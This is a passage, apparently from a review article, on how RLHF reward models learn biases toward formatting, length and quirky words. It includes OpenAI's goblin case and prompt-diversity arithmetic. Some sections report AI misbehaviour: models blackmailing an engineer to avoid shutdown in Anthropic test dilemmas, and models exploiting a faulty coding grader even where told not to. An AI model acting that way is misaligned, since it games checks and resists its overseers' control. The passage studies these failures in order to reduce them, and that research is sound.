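Their alternative gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the sum of the two. An extra loss term penalises any correlation between the quality score and the number of list items or bold words, and rewards correlation between the format score and those counts. After training, developers use only the quality score.

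| Repair | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists | Average RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Delete affected pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Two-part reward | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

(The last column averages four categories of the test, without the pairs in which only one answer had the format.)

Both repairs removed nearly all of the preference, but only the two-part reward did so without lowering accuracy, which fell six points with deletion. The two-part reward needed an adjustment for bold text, which appears in so few answers that many training batches contain none, making the correlation unstable. The first version cut accuracy on chat from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping the pairs by whether they contained bold text, and skipping the extra term when none did, restored it to 98.0%.

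Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy against the repaired reward, so they didn't show that the policy would stop adding lists. An even split on contrast pairs may also be the wrong target, because the human verdicts that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected suggest that users may share some of the preference for lists.

### How much of the reward is length

Answers also tend to get longer during RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced much of the increase to the reward model, whereas earlier researchers had mostly attributed it to PPO. They trained Llama-7B policies on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by users' votes, and RLCD has 40,000 synthetic pairs of conversational replies.

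To separate the effect of length from PPO's other effects on reward, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward within each group before and after PPO. If PPO only lengthens answers, more of them fall into the higher-scoring groups, but the average within each group stays the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
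| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The WebGPT comparisons showed the weakest preference for longer answers, yet the reward model trained on them depended most on length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Length, like list formatting, is probably easier for a network to detect than the other reasons behind raters' choices. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of those choices correctly.

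The 98% is a rough figure, because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. Tripling β to 0.12 kept the lengths before and after PPO closer together, but length still accounted for 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 44% on Stack and 81% on RLCD. A gain due to length isn't necessarily worthless, since a longer answer may contain more information.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. The reward rose until the answer reached a target length and fell beyond it. Raters simulated with OpenAI's models compared the resulting answers with the starting model's. The length-only policies won 56% of these comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%. With 500 prompts per dataset, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

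The simulated raters do not seem to have chosen answers for length alone. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must therefore have changed the content as well. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, because without it the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Still, the learned reward models did no better by this measure than a token count.

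They also discarded some comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens on average, shorter than the starting model's, and the simulated raters preferred them 57% of the time to answers from ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on the balanced comparisons had 52.6% accuracy, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62 and PPO still lengthened the answers, so equalising the wins wasn't enough to remove the bias.

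Reward models have changed since then. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems, comparing an incorrect answer with either a concise correct one or a much longer correct one. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured length, but several recent models sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. They didn't train policies, but they did measure how reward correlated with length on ordinary requests. Among answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 on a similar measure for Singhal and colleagues' reward models. The earlier figures are therefore a poor guide to current reward models.

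The implicit reward learned by DPO can still depend on length even when the developer penalises it. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier experiments with a length penalty produced shorter answers, but length still explained 19–37% of the variation in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings, measured on answers sampled from the trained policy. With ordinary DPO, the correlation with length was weak on the training comparisons but substantial on the policy's own answers, so checking only the training comparisons would have missed the bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that a second biased attribute remained after its developers had corrected for length.

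### More comparisons and overoptimisation

Zhang and colleagues changed what the comparisons favoured, while other experiments change the number of comparisons and measure how far developers can optimise a policy before quality falls. These experiments require judging many policies, which is expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxy scores, and scored the results with the gold model.

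As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

where a describes the initial improvement and b how quickly further optimisation spoils it. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = a/(2b) and has a height of a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both the useful distance and the best achievable gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

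Larger proxy models had a smaller b. More comparisons also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but the effect didn't follow such a simple formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The KL penalty acted much like stopping early, in that it limited how far the policy moved but didn't raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

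Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing formula with newer models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest gold score grew in line with √(ln M), which is very slow. An increase from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds 0.42 to √(ln M), while one from 30,000 to 300,000 adds only 0.34.

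Their theory treats the policy as choosing among answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. With a KL budget of K, the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the rewards and p is the chance that a given answer suits the prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, so the KL budget should grow only with ln M. A developer with ten times as many comparisons can afford a little more optimisation, not ten times as much.

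Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered 1,000. The improvement could come from more prompts as much as from more comparisons. Instead of training policies, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the optimal policy.

New comparisons on the optimised policy's own answers may help in a different way. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·ln k to the gold score. They didn't test this prediction, but it matches a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which says retraining slows overoptimisation with smaller gains each time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the gap between proxy and gold scores closed at different speeds depending on whether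 developers combined the comparisons from all rounds or kept only the latest.

### When the gold judge shares the bias

A gold reward model makes these experiments affordable, but its scores define quality, including any biases it has. If both it and the proxy give higher scores to lists, a policy that puts lists everywhere will seem to have improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and a taste shared by the raters would appear as such a mismatch.

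In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to choose between pairs of new answers. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, rated the policies. In one of the settings with high gold ratings, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. A different, larger model compared stories from policies trained with two kinds of judge. It chose the story from the kind of policy the gold judge favoured in 42 of 80 cases, close to the 40 expected by chance.

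The same experiments complicate two earlier findings. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs of stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict, but the policies trained with them had lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight settings. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be responsible. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected overoptimisation, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they tested only two sizes. With the reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. With the verdict-only judges, larger policies kept reaching higher ratings.

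### Cause and its limits

The strongest causal evidence comes from the experiments that changed the comparisons. Adding bold-text pairs made a policy use more bold text, and balancing the Stack data made PPO's answers shorter. In both cases the researchers kept the rest of the procedure largely the same, although balancing also reduced the amount of data.

None of these experiments narrowed the prompts or the group of raters and then followed the effect to a policy. Zhang and colleagues inserted pairs with a clear contrast and the same verdict every time, whereas narrow feedback would usually produce a weaker and less consistent signal. But ordinary comparisons can have effects just as large. Zhang and colleagues list two policies that other developers had trained from the same starting model without the inserted pairs. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and the other used lists in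 57.4%, both higher than any policy in the biased experiment. Some of the rise in that experiment might therefore have happened without the inserted pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also shows examples in which DPO with an unaltered reward model gave Gemma 2 and Llama 3 longer answers with more bold text and paragraph breaks.

The policies in the formatting, length and story-writing experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to train a 70-billion-parameter model. The evidence that these patterns spread is fairly secure, because lists, bold text and tokens can be counted without a judge. It is much less certain whether the answers got better or worse, because another model judged their quality in all these experiments.

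## How a rewarded habit spreads to other prompts and later models

Rewarding a habit on one kind of prompt can change a policy's answers to other kinds, because the same weights produce both the reply to a coding question and a letter of condolence. The objective averages the reward over the training prompts only, so it doesn't penalise the habit when it appears on prompts outside that set.

### One set of weights

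Suppose a chatbot has an optional whimsical personality. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, switches it on. The reward for whimsy applies only when this system prompt is present, and it happens to favour answers that mention goblins. Write the log-odds that an answer mentions a goblin as

w + s + t · N

where w is the starting value and N is 1 with the whimsical system prompt and 0 without it. Training can raise s, a general tendency to mention goblins, or t, a tendency specific to the personality.

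Every rewarded answer was produced with the system prompt (N = 1), so s and t share the credit equally, as correctness and lists did in the troubleshooting comparisons. If training multiplies the odds of a goblin by 16 with the system prompt, s and t each gain ln 4, and the gain in s raises the odds fourfold without the prompt. If the network's internal signal for s is three times as strong as the one for t, s accounts for nine tenths of the increase in log-odds, and the odds without the prompt rise about twelvefold.

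The KL penalty can stop this only on prompts where developers apply it. If the batches also include ordinary prompts, where the penalty applies but goblins earn no reward, the best policy keeps s at zero and puts the whole increase in t. s still rises at first because the penalty has zero gradient at the starting point, and some of that rise may remain if training ends early. If the batches contain only whimsical prompts, or the developers have turned the penalty off, nothing in training favours raising t rather than s.

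### When answers become training data

A habit can also reach a new model through its training examples. Suppose the previous model wrote a fraction m of the examples and mentioned goblins in a small fraction q of those, and no other examples mention goblins. A new model that imitates the examples faithfully starts out mentioning goblins in a fraction mq of its answers. If reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of a mention by M, the rate becomes about mqM, so goblins become more common from one model to the next whenever mM is greater than 1.

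If half the examples come from the previous model and the reward gap equals β, M is e, or 2.72, and each model mentions goblins 1.36 times as often as the one before. If the developers remove the reward, M falls to 1 and the rate halves with each model, so the habit continues after the reward is gone. It lasts longer if developers use only top-scoring answers as examples. When they keep the best of every 16 answers, a rare word that reliably makes an answer score highest becomes nearly 16 times as common in the examples as in the original answers.

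The new model's KL penalty doesn't help, because its reference policy already mentions goblins. The penalty now resists getting rid of them.

### OpenAI's goblins

Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, though it may have begun earlier. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming at the time.

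A small reward could have produced the increase. Under the exponential formula, a reward gap equal to β raises the frequency of a rare word by 172%. If β is 0.1, that gap is only a tenth of a point.

GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures more often, and this time OpenAI broke the figures down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. The remaining third of goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality.

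OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is a positive reward gap in Shapira and colleagues' terms. OpenAI does not report the size of the gap or the number of datasets.

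That explained the goblins in Nerdy answers. To find out why they also appeared in other answers, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt. In the formula above, nearly all of the increase would have been in s. If the proportions stayed equal throughout, the 78-fold difference must come mostly from the prompt, which calls for playful language and would have led to more goblin mentions even before training.

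OpenAI describes the spread as a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model samples during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model that learns from them produces the word even more readily.

Evidence for the fourth step comes from a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, which found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The search also found suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

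After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The model itself didn't have to change, because the system prompt that led to most of the mentions was gone. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

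As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the text. The instruction changes what the model writes but not what it has learned. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want to keep the creature references.

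Before OpenAI gave its explanation, Gizmodo had reported on chat logs from a Google employee, Barron Roth, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" in several messages in a single day. The cause is less certain than the habit, because the only account of it is OpenAI's reconstruction of its own training. OpenAI didn't train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. Mentions of goblins would also have risen in both conditions if some other reward had favoured playful answers everywhere. And since GPT-5.5 may have had both the contaminated examples and the faulty reward, we can't tell from its use of the word how much the examples contributed.

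The audit has the usual difficulty separating the effects of correlated features. Answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. The word would spread either way, but if playfulness was the cause, removing creature words from the examples would leave that cause in place, and another whimsical word could become common instead.

OpenAI also doesn't explain how it built the reward. It might have trained a reward model on comparisons by human raters, who have favourite words. Or it might have had another language model grade answers against a description of the personality, in which case the goblins didn't come from narrow human feedback. The later steps of the loop would work the same way with either reward.

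### Training that stays narrow

Developers often have the opposite problem, where a behaviour they train on one kind of prompt fails to appear on others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also reasoned about the ethics reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these answers reduced it to about 1%.

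But training on these dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. In another dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful answers. This dataset was less like the test and had one twenty-eighth as much text, but training on it worked as well on the test and produced the best overall score for misbehaviour in the audits.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because the Claude 4 models' safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chat, didn't carry over well to tasks in which the model used tools. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the training's effect seems to have depended partly on the model playing Claude. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, concludes more broadly from Anthropic's experience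 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A rewarded habit doesn't always spread. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the improvement carried over to subjects absent from the training and to other alignment tests. With two other models, the results were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

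None of this directly contradicts the goblin story. To behave well in an unfamiliar dilemma, a model has to recognise what is at stake and resist any pressure to act otherwise. It can mention a goblin in almost any answer, with little pressure not to. The published cases are also a skewed sample, because developers test whether good behaviour has spread and report when it hasn't, but notice a verbal tic only if it spreads.

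### What decides how far a habit spreads

The closest thing to a controlled test of the goblin habit came six months later, in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that all mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt in each run. They then counted mentions of goblins under that system prompt and under others, including one for a world-weary detective and one with OpenAI's own ban on creatures. They did the same for sycophancy, short reasoning and cheating on coding tests. Using 15 system prompts per behaviour with each base model gave them 120 fine-tuned models.

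When Qwen3-4B was trained with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", its habit of mentioning goblins spread to other prompts. It mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under the others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, with a difference of 61.9 percentage points between it and the rest. Across training runs with three such personas, goblins appeared on average in 63.8% of answers with the persona and 0.4% without.

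This appears to be the reverse of OpenAI's finding because OpenAI compared proportional increases, whereas Zhao and colleagues subtracted one rate from another. In Zhao and colleagues' persona runs, goblins were about 160 times as common with the persona as without it, compared with about 78 times in ChatGPT. If 5% of ChatGPT's Nerdy answers had mentioned a goblin, about 0.06% of other answers would have, and Zhao and colleagues' measure would have classed that habit as narrow too. Untrained models rarely mention goblins, so even 0.4% may be a large proportional increase. A leak of that size is easy to miss in an experiment but becomes obvious when hundreds of millions of people use the product.

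In their next experiment, they trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it again under a persona. This may help explain why successive models mentioned goblins more often.

| Goblin training | Answers with goblins, persona prompt | Answers with goblins, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

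Persona training left the goblin rate under other prompts at 0.4% in a fresh model, but raised it by more than 21 percentage points in a model that already had the habit. So once training on reused answers has made goblins an occasional part of a model's ordinary behaviour, rewarding them under one personality may spread them much further than it did the first time. However, every training example in this experiment contained a goblin, a far higher proportion than anything in OpenAI's account.

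Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that a model has a default persona which influences its answers under every system prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default would change this persona, while training under an unusual prompt would have a more local effect. To measure closeness, they averaged the network's internal activations over 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and calculated the distance from the average with no added prompt. The greater a prompt's distance before training, the less the habit learned under it spread to other prompts. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

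They also tried to locate the habit in the network by overwriting some of a trained model's activations with those of the untrained model. In models with narrow goblins, overwriting the activations at the system prompt removed much of the habit. In the helpful-assistant model, removing it required overwriting the activations at the few tokens that introduce every answer, whatever the system prompt. This is roughly what one would expect if t depends on the activations at the system prompt and s on those at the tokens that introduce the answer.

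Distance from the default can't fully explain how much a habit spreads. Under the same nerdy prompt, the gap between the training prompt and the others was 61.9 points for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for cheating on tests. Cheating may have spread more because the user's message includes how the answer will be scored, so the cue for cheating is present under any system prompt.

Changing the distance also had uneven effects. Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to answer web texts under the nerdy prompt as it would with no prompt, which removed nearly all of the distance. When they then taught it to cheat under the nerdy prompt, it cheated just as often under the other prompts. For goblins, however, the gap between prompts fell only to 51.3 points.

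Earlier training can also affect which values a model learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of intended values before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which statement the documents had discussed. Habits can even come from text in which no assistant appears. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), a model trained on stories absorbs traits from the human characters it resembles. In one version of the experiment, the trait was talking like a pirate, or in Shakespearean English, whenever someone was rude.

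If a habit spreads because nothing in the objective confines it to the training prompt, adding a term that does should stop the spread. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty on the model's answers with no system prompt and repeated the helpful-assistant training. The goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while under the training prompt it rose slightly, to 61.0%. The penalty covered only one of the other prompts, but the rate fell under the rest too. Mixing in the original model's own answers to ordinary prompts worked equally well.

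All of these goblin experiments used imitation. Zhao and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks to any answer that supplied its own test function, even one that tested nothing. Under the training prompt, 49.8% of answers exploited the fault. Under three other prompts, between 41.8% and 54.7% did, and one of the two highest rates came under a prompt that explicitly forbade it. Every problem mentioned the test function, so the opportunity to exploit the fault was always visible.

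With the extra penalty, the exploit rate was only 0.2%, even under the training prompt. An ordinary KL penalty of the same weight also eliminated the exploit but lost more of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose from 38.0% before training to 40.7% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with the new one, but it varied by several points between runs, so the new penalty's advantage is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the policy has to find an exploit by chance before the reward can reinforce it, and that the penalty made this less likely. They didn't test rewarding a word that the policy already uses occasionally, which it wouldn't have to discover.

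## What variety of prompts the data need

An extra penalty can limit a habit during training, but it is better if the comparisons never reward the habit. Incidental features therefore have to vary independently of quality across the prompts, so that lists appear in wrong answers as well as right ones. The prompts also have to cover the kinds of request on which developers will train the policy and for which people will use it. Ten thousand versions of the router question meet neither requirement, because the correct answer is always a list and no prompt calls for a different kind of writing, such as a letter of condolence.

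### How many contrast pairs it takes

The troubleshooting comparisons determined only the sum a + b, where a is the reward for correctness and b is the reward for a list. Suppose the developers add m contrast pairs, each with two equally good answers that differ only in whether they include a list. The reward model predicts that the answer with the list wins with probability σ(b), so these pairs measure b directly.

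If raters don't care about lists, the true b is 0 and each verdict is a coin toss. The share of pairs that lists win then has a standard error of 0.5/√m. Near an even split, the log-odds change four times as fast as the share, so

standard error of b ≈ 2/√m

A hundred pairs leave an error of 0.2 points, and 400 leave 0.1.

An error of 0.1 points sounds harmless. But under the exponential formula it multiplies the policy's odds of using a list by exp(0.1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.1. An error of 0.2 multiplies them by 7.4. If 5% of condolence letters contained lists before training, the best policy would use them in 13% or 28%. (The error is just as likely to be negative, in which case lists become rarer.)

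To find how many pairs are enough, let f be the largest factor that the developers will tolerate from an error of one standard error. Then

2/(β√m) = ln f, so m = 4/(β ln f)²

With f = 1.5 and β = 0.1, this gives about 2,400 pairs, and the share of letters with lists rises from 5% to just over 7%. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.01, which some developers use, raises the number of pairs to about 240,000. An estimate misses by more than one standard error about one time in three, so keeping the factor within 1.5 in 95% of cases takes more pairs, about 9,300 at β = 0.1.

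The calculation makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that each verdict is independent, that the two answers differ only in the list, and that the reward model fits the data as well as its two features allow. It also assumes that the policy reaches its optimum, but PPO usually doesn't get that far, so the real effect of an error is probably smaller. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that a list is worth the same on every prompt. If the reward model instead learns a separate value for each of 20 kinds of prompt, it needs about 2,400 pairs of each kind, or 48,000 in all. A real network shares some of what it learns between kinds of prompt, so the number it needs is probably between 2,400 and 48,000.

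Pairs that set correct prose against a wrong list can also separate b from a, since b is half the difference between a + b and a − b. If raters care only about correctness and the old comparisons are plentiful, m new pairs give b a standard error of about 1.25/√m, so 950 of them estimate b as precisely as 2,400 pairs whose two answers are equally good. This works only if correctness is worth the same number of points in the old and new comparisons.

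Developers also don't need a separate set of pairs for each feature. If ten features vary independently of each other and of quality, one comparison gives information about every feature that differs between its two answers. When all ten differ in every pair and raters care about none of them, 2,400 comparisons measure each feature as precisely as they would measure lists alone, though at least one of the ten estimates will almost certainly be off by more than a standard error. Naturally varied data are useful for this reason, since developers rarely know beforehand which features will cause problems.

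### When comparisons share a prompt

Nearly all of the 2,400 pairs have to come from different prompts. Someone asking how to change a tyre with one hand free may have an unusually strong need for a numbered list. If ten comparisons use that prompt, that need affects all ten verdicts.

Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same prompt, and v the variance of a single verdict. The sum of k verdicts on one prompt has variance

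kv + k(k − 1)ρv = kv[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Independent verdicts would give kv. So N comparisons, with k on each prompt, are worth only

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts and ρ at 0.5, that is 10,000/5.5, or about 1,800. Another 10,000 comparisons on the same prompts would add fewer than 90 to this effective sample size, which can never exceed 2,000. Another 10,000 on 1,000 new prompts would double it.

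The value of 0.5 is only illustrative. At ρ = 0.05, the first 10,000 comparisons are worth about 6,900 independent ones, and repeating prompts does little harm. The correlation also depends on what the developers want to learn. Repeated comparisons help them learn what raters want on one particular prompt, but are a poor way to find out whether raters like lists in general.

Near-duplicate prompts behave like repeated ones. If comparisons on 1,000 rewordings of the router question have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, together they give about as much information as two independent comparisons.

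### More prompts or more answers

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of this arithmetic in *Does RLHF Scale?*, training reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series they used all the questions and varied the number of sampled solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting with an eighth of them. The two series can be compared at the same size, because 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both make 55,000 training examples.

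They then had each reward model choose the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems. Both additions helped, but at equal size the reward models trained on more questions consistently did better. Their advantage was larger when choosing from 64 solutions, which gives the reward model's mistakes more chances to affect the choice. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost in a straight line as questions were added.

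This result fits the formula. At ρ = 0.5, the 55,000 examples count as about 18,000 independent examples when spread over all the questions and about 2,700 when concentrated on an eighth of them. But each solution had a label for whether it was correct, so the experiment involved no raters or matters of taste. It also varied the number of questions only within mathematics, a much narrower kind of variety than adding letters and recipes.

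Developers who use DPO report something similar. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that reusing a dataset's 64,000 prompts to make 383,000 comparisons gave similar results on average to the original dataset, whereas adding new prompts improved performance. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the Ling language models, reports that repeating prompts with newly sampled answers slightly lowered performance.

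Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, came to the opposite conclusion. They started from Anthropic's public comparisons, which have two answers per prompt, and added up to two more answers from other language models. With the total number of answers fixed, they compared many prompts with two answers each against fewer prompts with three or four. Half as many prompts with four answers each worked better than the full number with two in every setting they tried, with two base models and two training methods.

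The table shows one of those methods, preference ranking optimisation (PRO), which trains a policy to favour the better answers in a ranking. The policy is OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and the scores come from a public reward model.

| Starting data | Score | With twice the prompts | With twice the answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 prompts, 2 answers each | 47.64 | 50.13 | 52.28 |
| 12,000 prompts, 2 answers each | 52.78 | 53.78 | 55.30 |

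Song and colleagues suggest that a few prompts are enough to bring out abilities a language model already has, while more answers give it a clearer signal. But there are more mundane explanations.

Both budgets contain 2N answers, but they give different numbers of comparisons. N prompts with two answers each give N pairs. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, so N/2 prompts with four answers each give 3N. Some of those pairs are redundant, but PRO still learns from a richer ranking.

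Extra answers also raise the quality of what the policy imitates. Song and colleagues' other method, supervised fine-tuning, used only the top-ranked answer to each prompt. It improved with longer rankings too, and it can only have done so because the best of four answers tends to score higher than the best of two. Training on the best of several answers is rejection sampling, which doesn't require the policy to learn anything more about why one answer is better.

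The result may also depend on how the answers were scored. The reward model that ranked the training answers and the one that scored the finished policies both came from the OpenAssistant project, so they may share biases. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the scores, which makes it less likely that the whole effect is an artefact of the scoring, but GPT-4 has its own biases.

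The two experiments don't really contradict each other. Hou and colleagues tested whether a reward model could recognise correct answers to new questions. Song and colleagues trained policies directly, without fitting a new reward model, and tested whether another reward model scored the results highly. The task, the source of the answers and the measure all differed, and nobody has changed them one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. The result on mathematics seems the better guide to keeping incidental features out of a reward model, because correctness labels don't favour an answer for containing a list. That result doesn't justify collecting only two similar answers to every prompt, since some features vary only if the candidate answers do.

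Song and colleagues also tried to measure the variety of prompts with an index that multiplies the share of distinct two-word sequences in the prompts by the square root of the number of prompts. Policy scores were closer to linear in this index than in the number of prompts. But both the scores and the square root rise more and more slowly as data grow, so the better fit may owe little to the word sequences.

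A more direct test was to choose 6,000 additional prompts for their low overlap with existing ones instead of at random. Scores rose by at most 0.87 points in five of six comparisons and fell in the sixth. Measuring overlap by counting shared word sequences helps avoid literal repetition, but it can't detect that two differently worded questions both call for a numbered list of repairs.

### Matching the policy's prompts

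Even 2,400 well-made contrast pairs won't be enough if they all concern routers. They would show that raters of technical answers don't care about lists, but the reward model would still have to extrapolate to lists in condolence letters. If the policy then trains on such letters, its reward will depend on that extrapolation.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that training often became unstable or collapsed when the prompts were unlike those in the reward model's data. The developers attributed this to inaccurate rewards. Larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better. In the end, the developers trained the policy on a subset of the reward model's prompts. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, for which automatic checks are more reliable, after finding that mathematics prompts at this stage lowered the score on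 the AIME25 mathematics test by 2%.

One solution is to narrow the policy's prompts to match the comparisons. This makes the rewards more trustworthy during training, but users will still ask for whatever they like, and a habit learned on the training prompts can spread to other requests. A general-purpose chatbot therefore still needs comparisons that cover a broad range of prompts.

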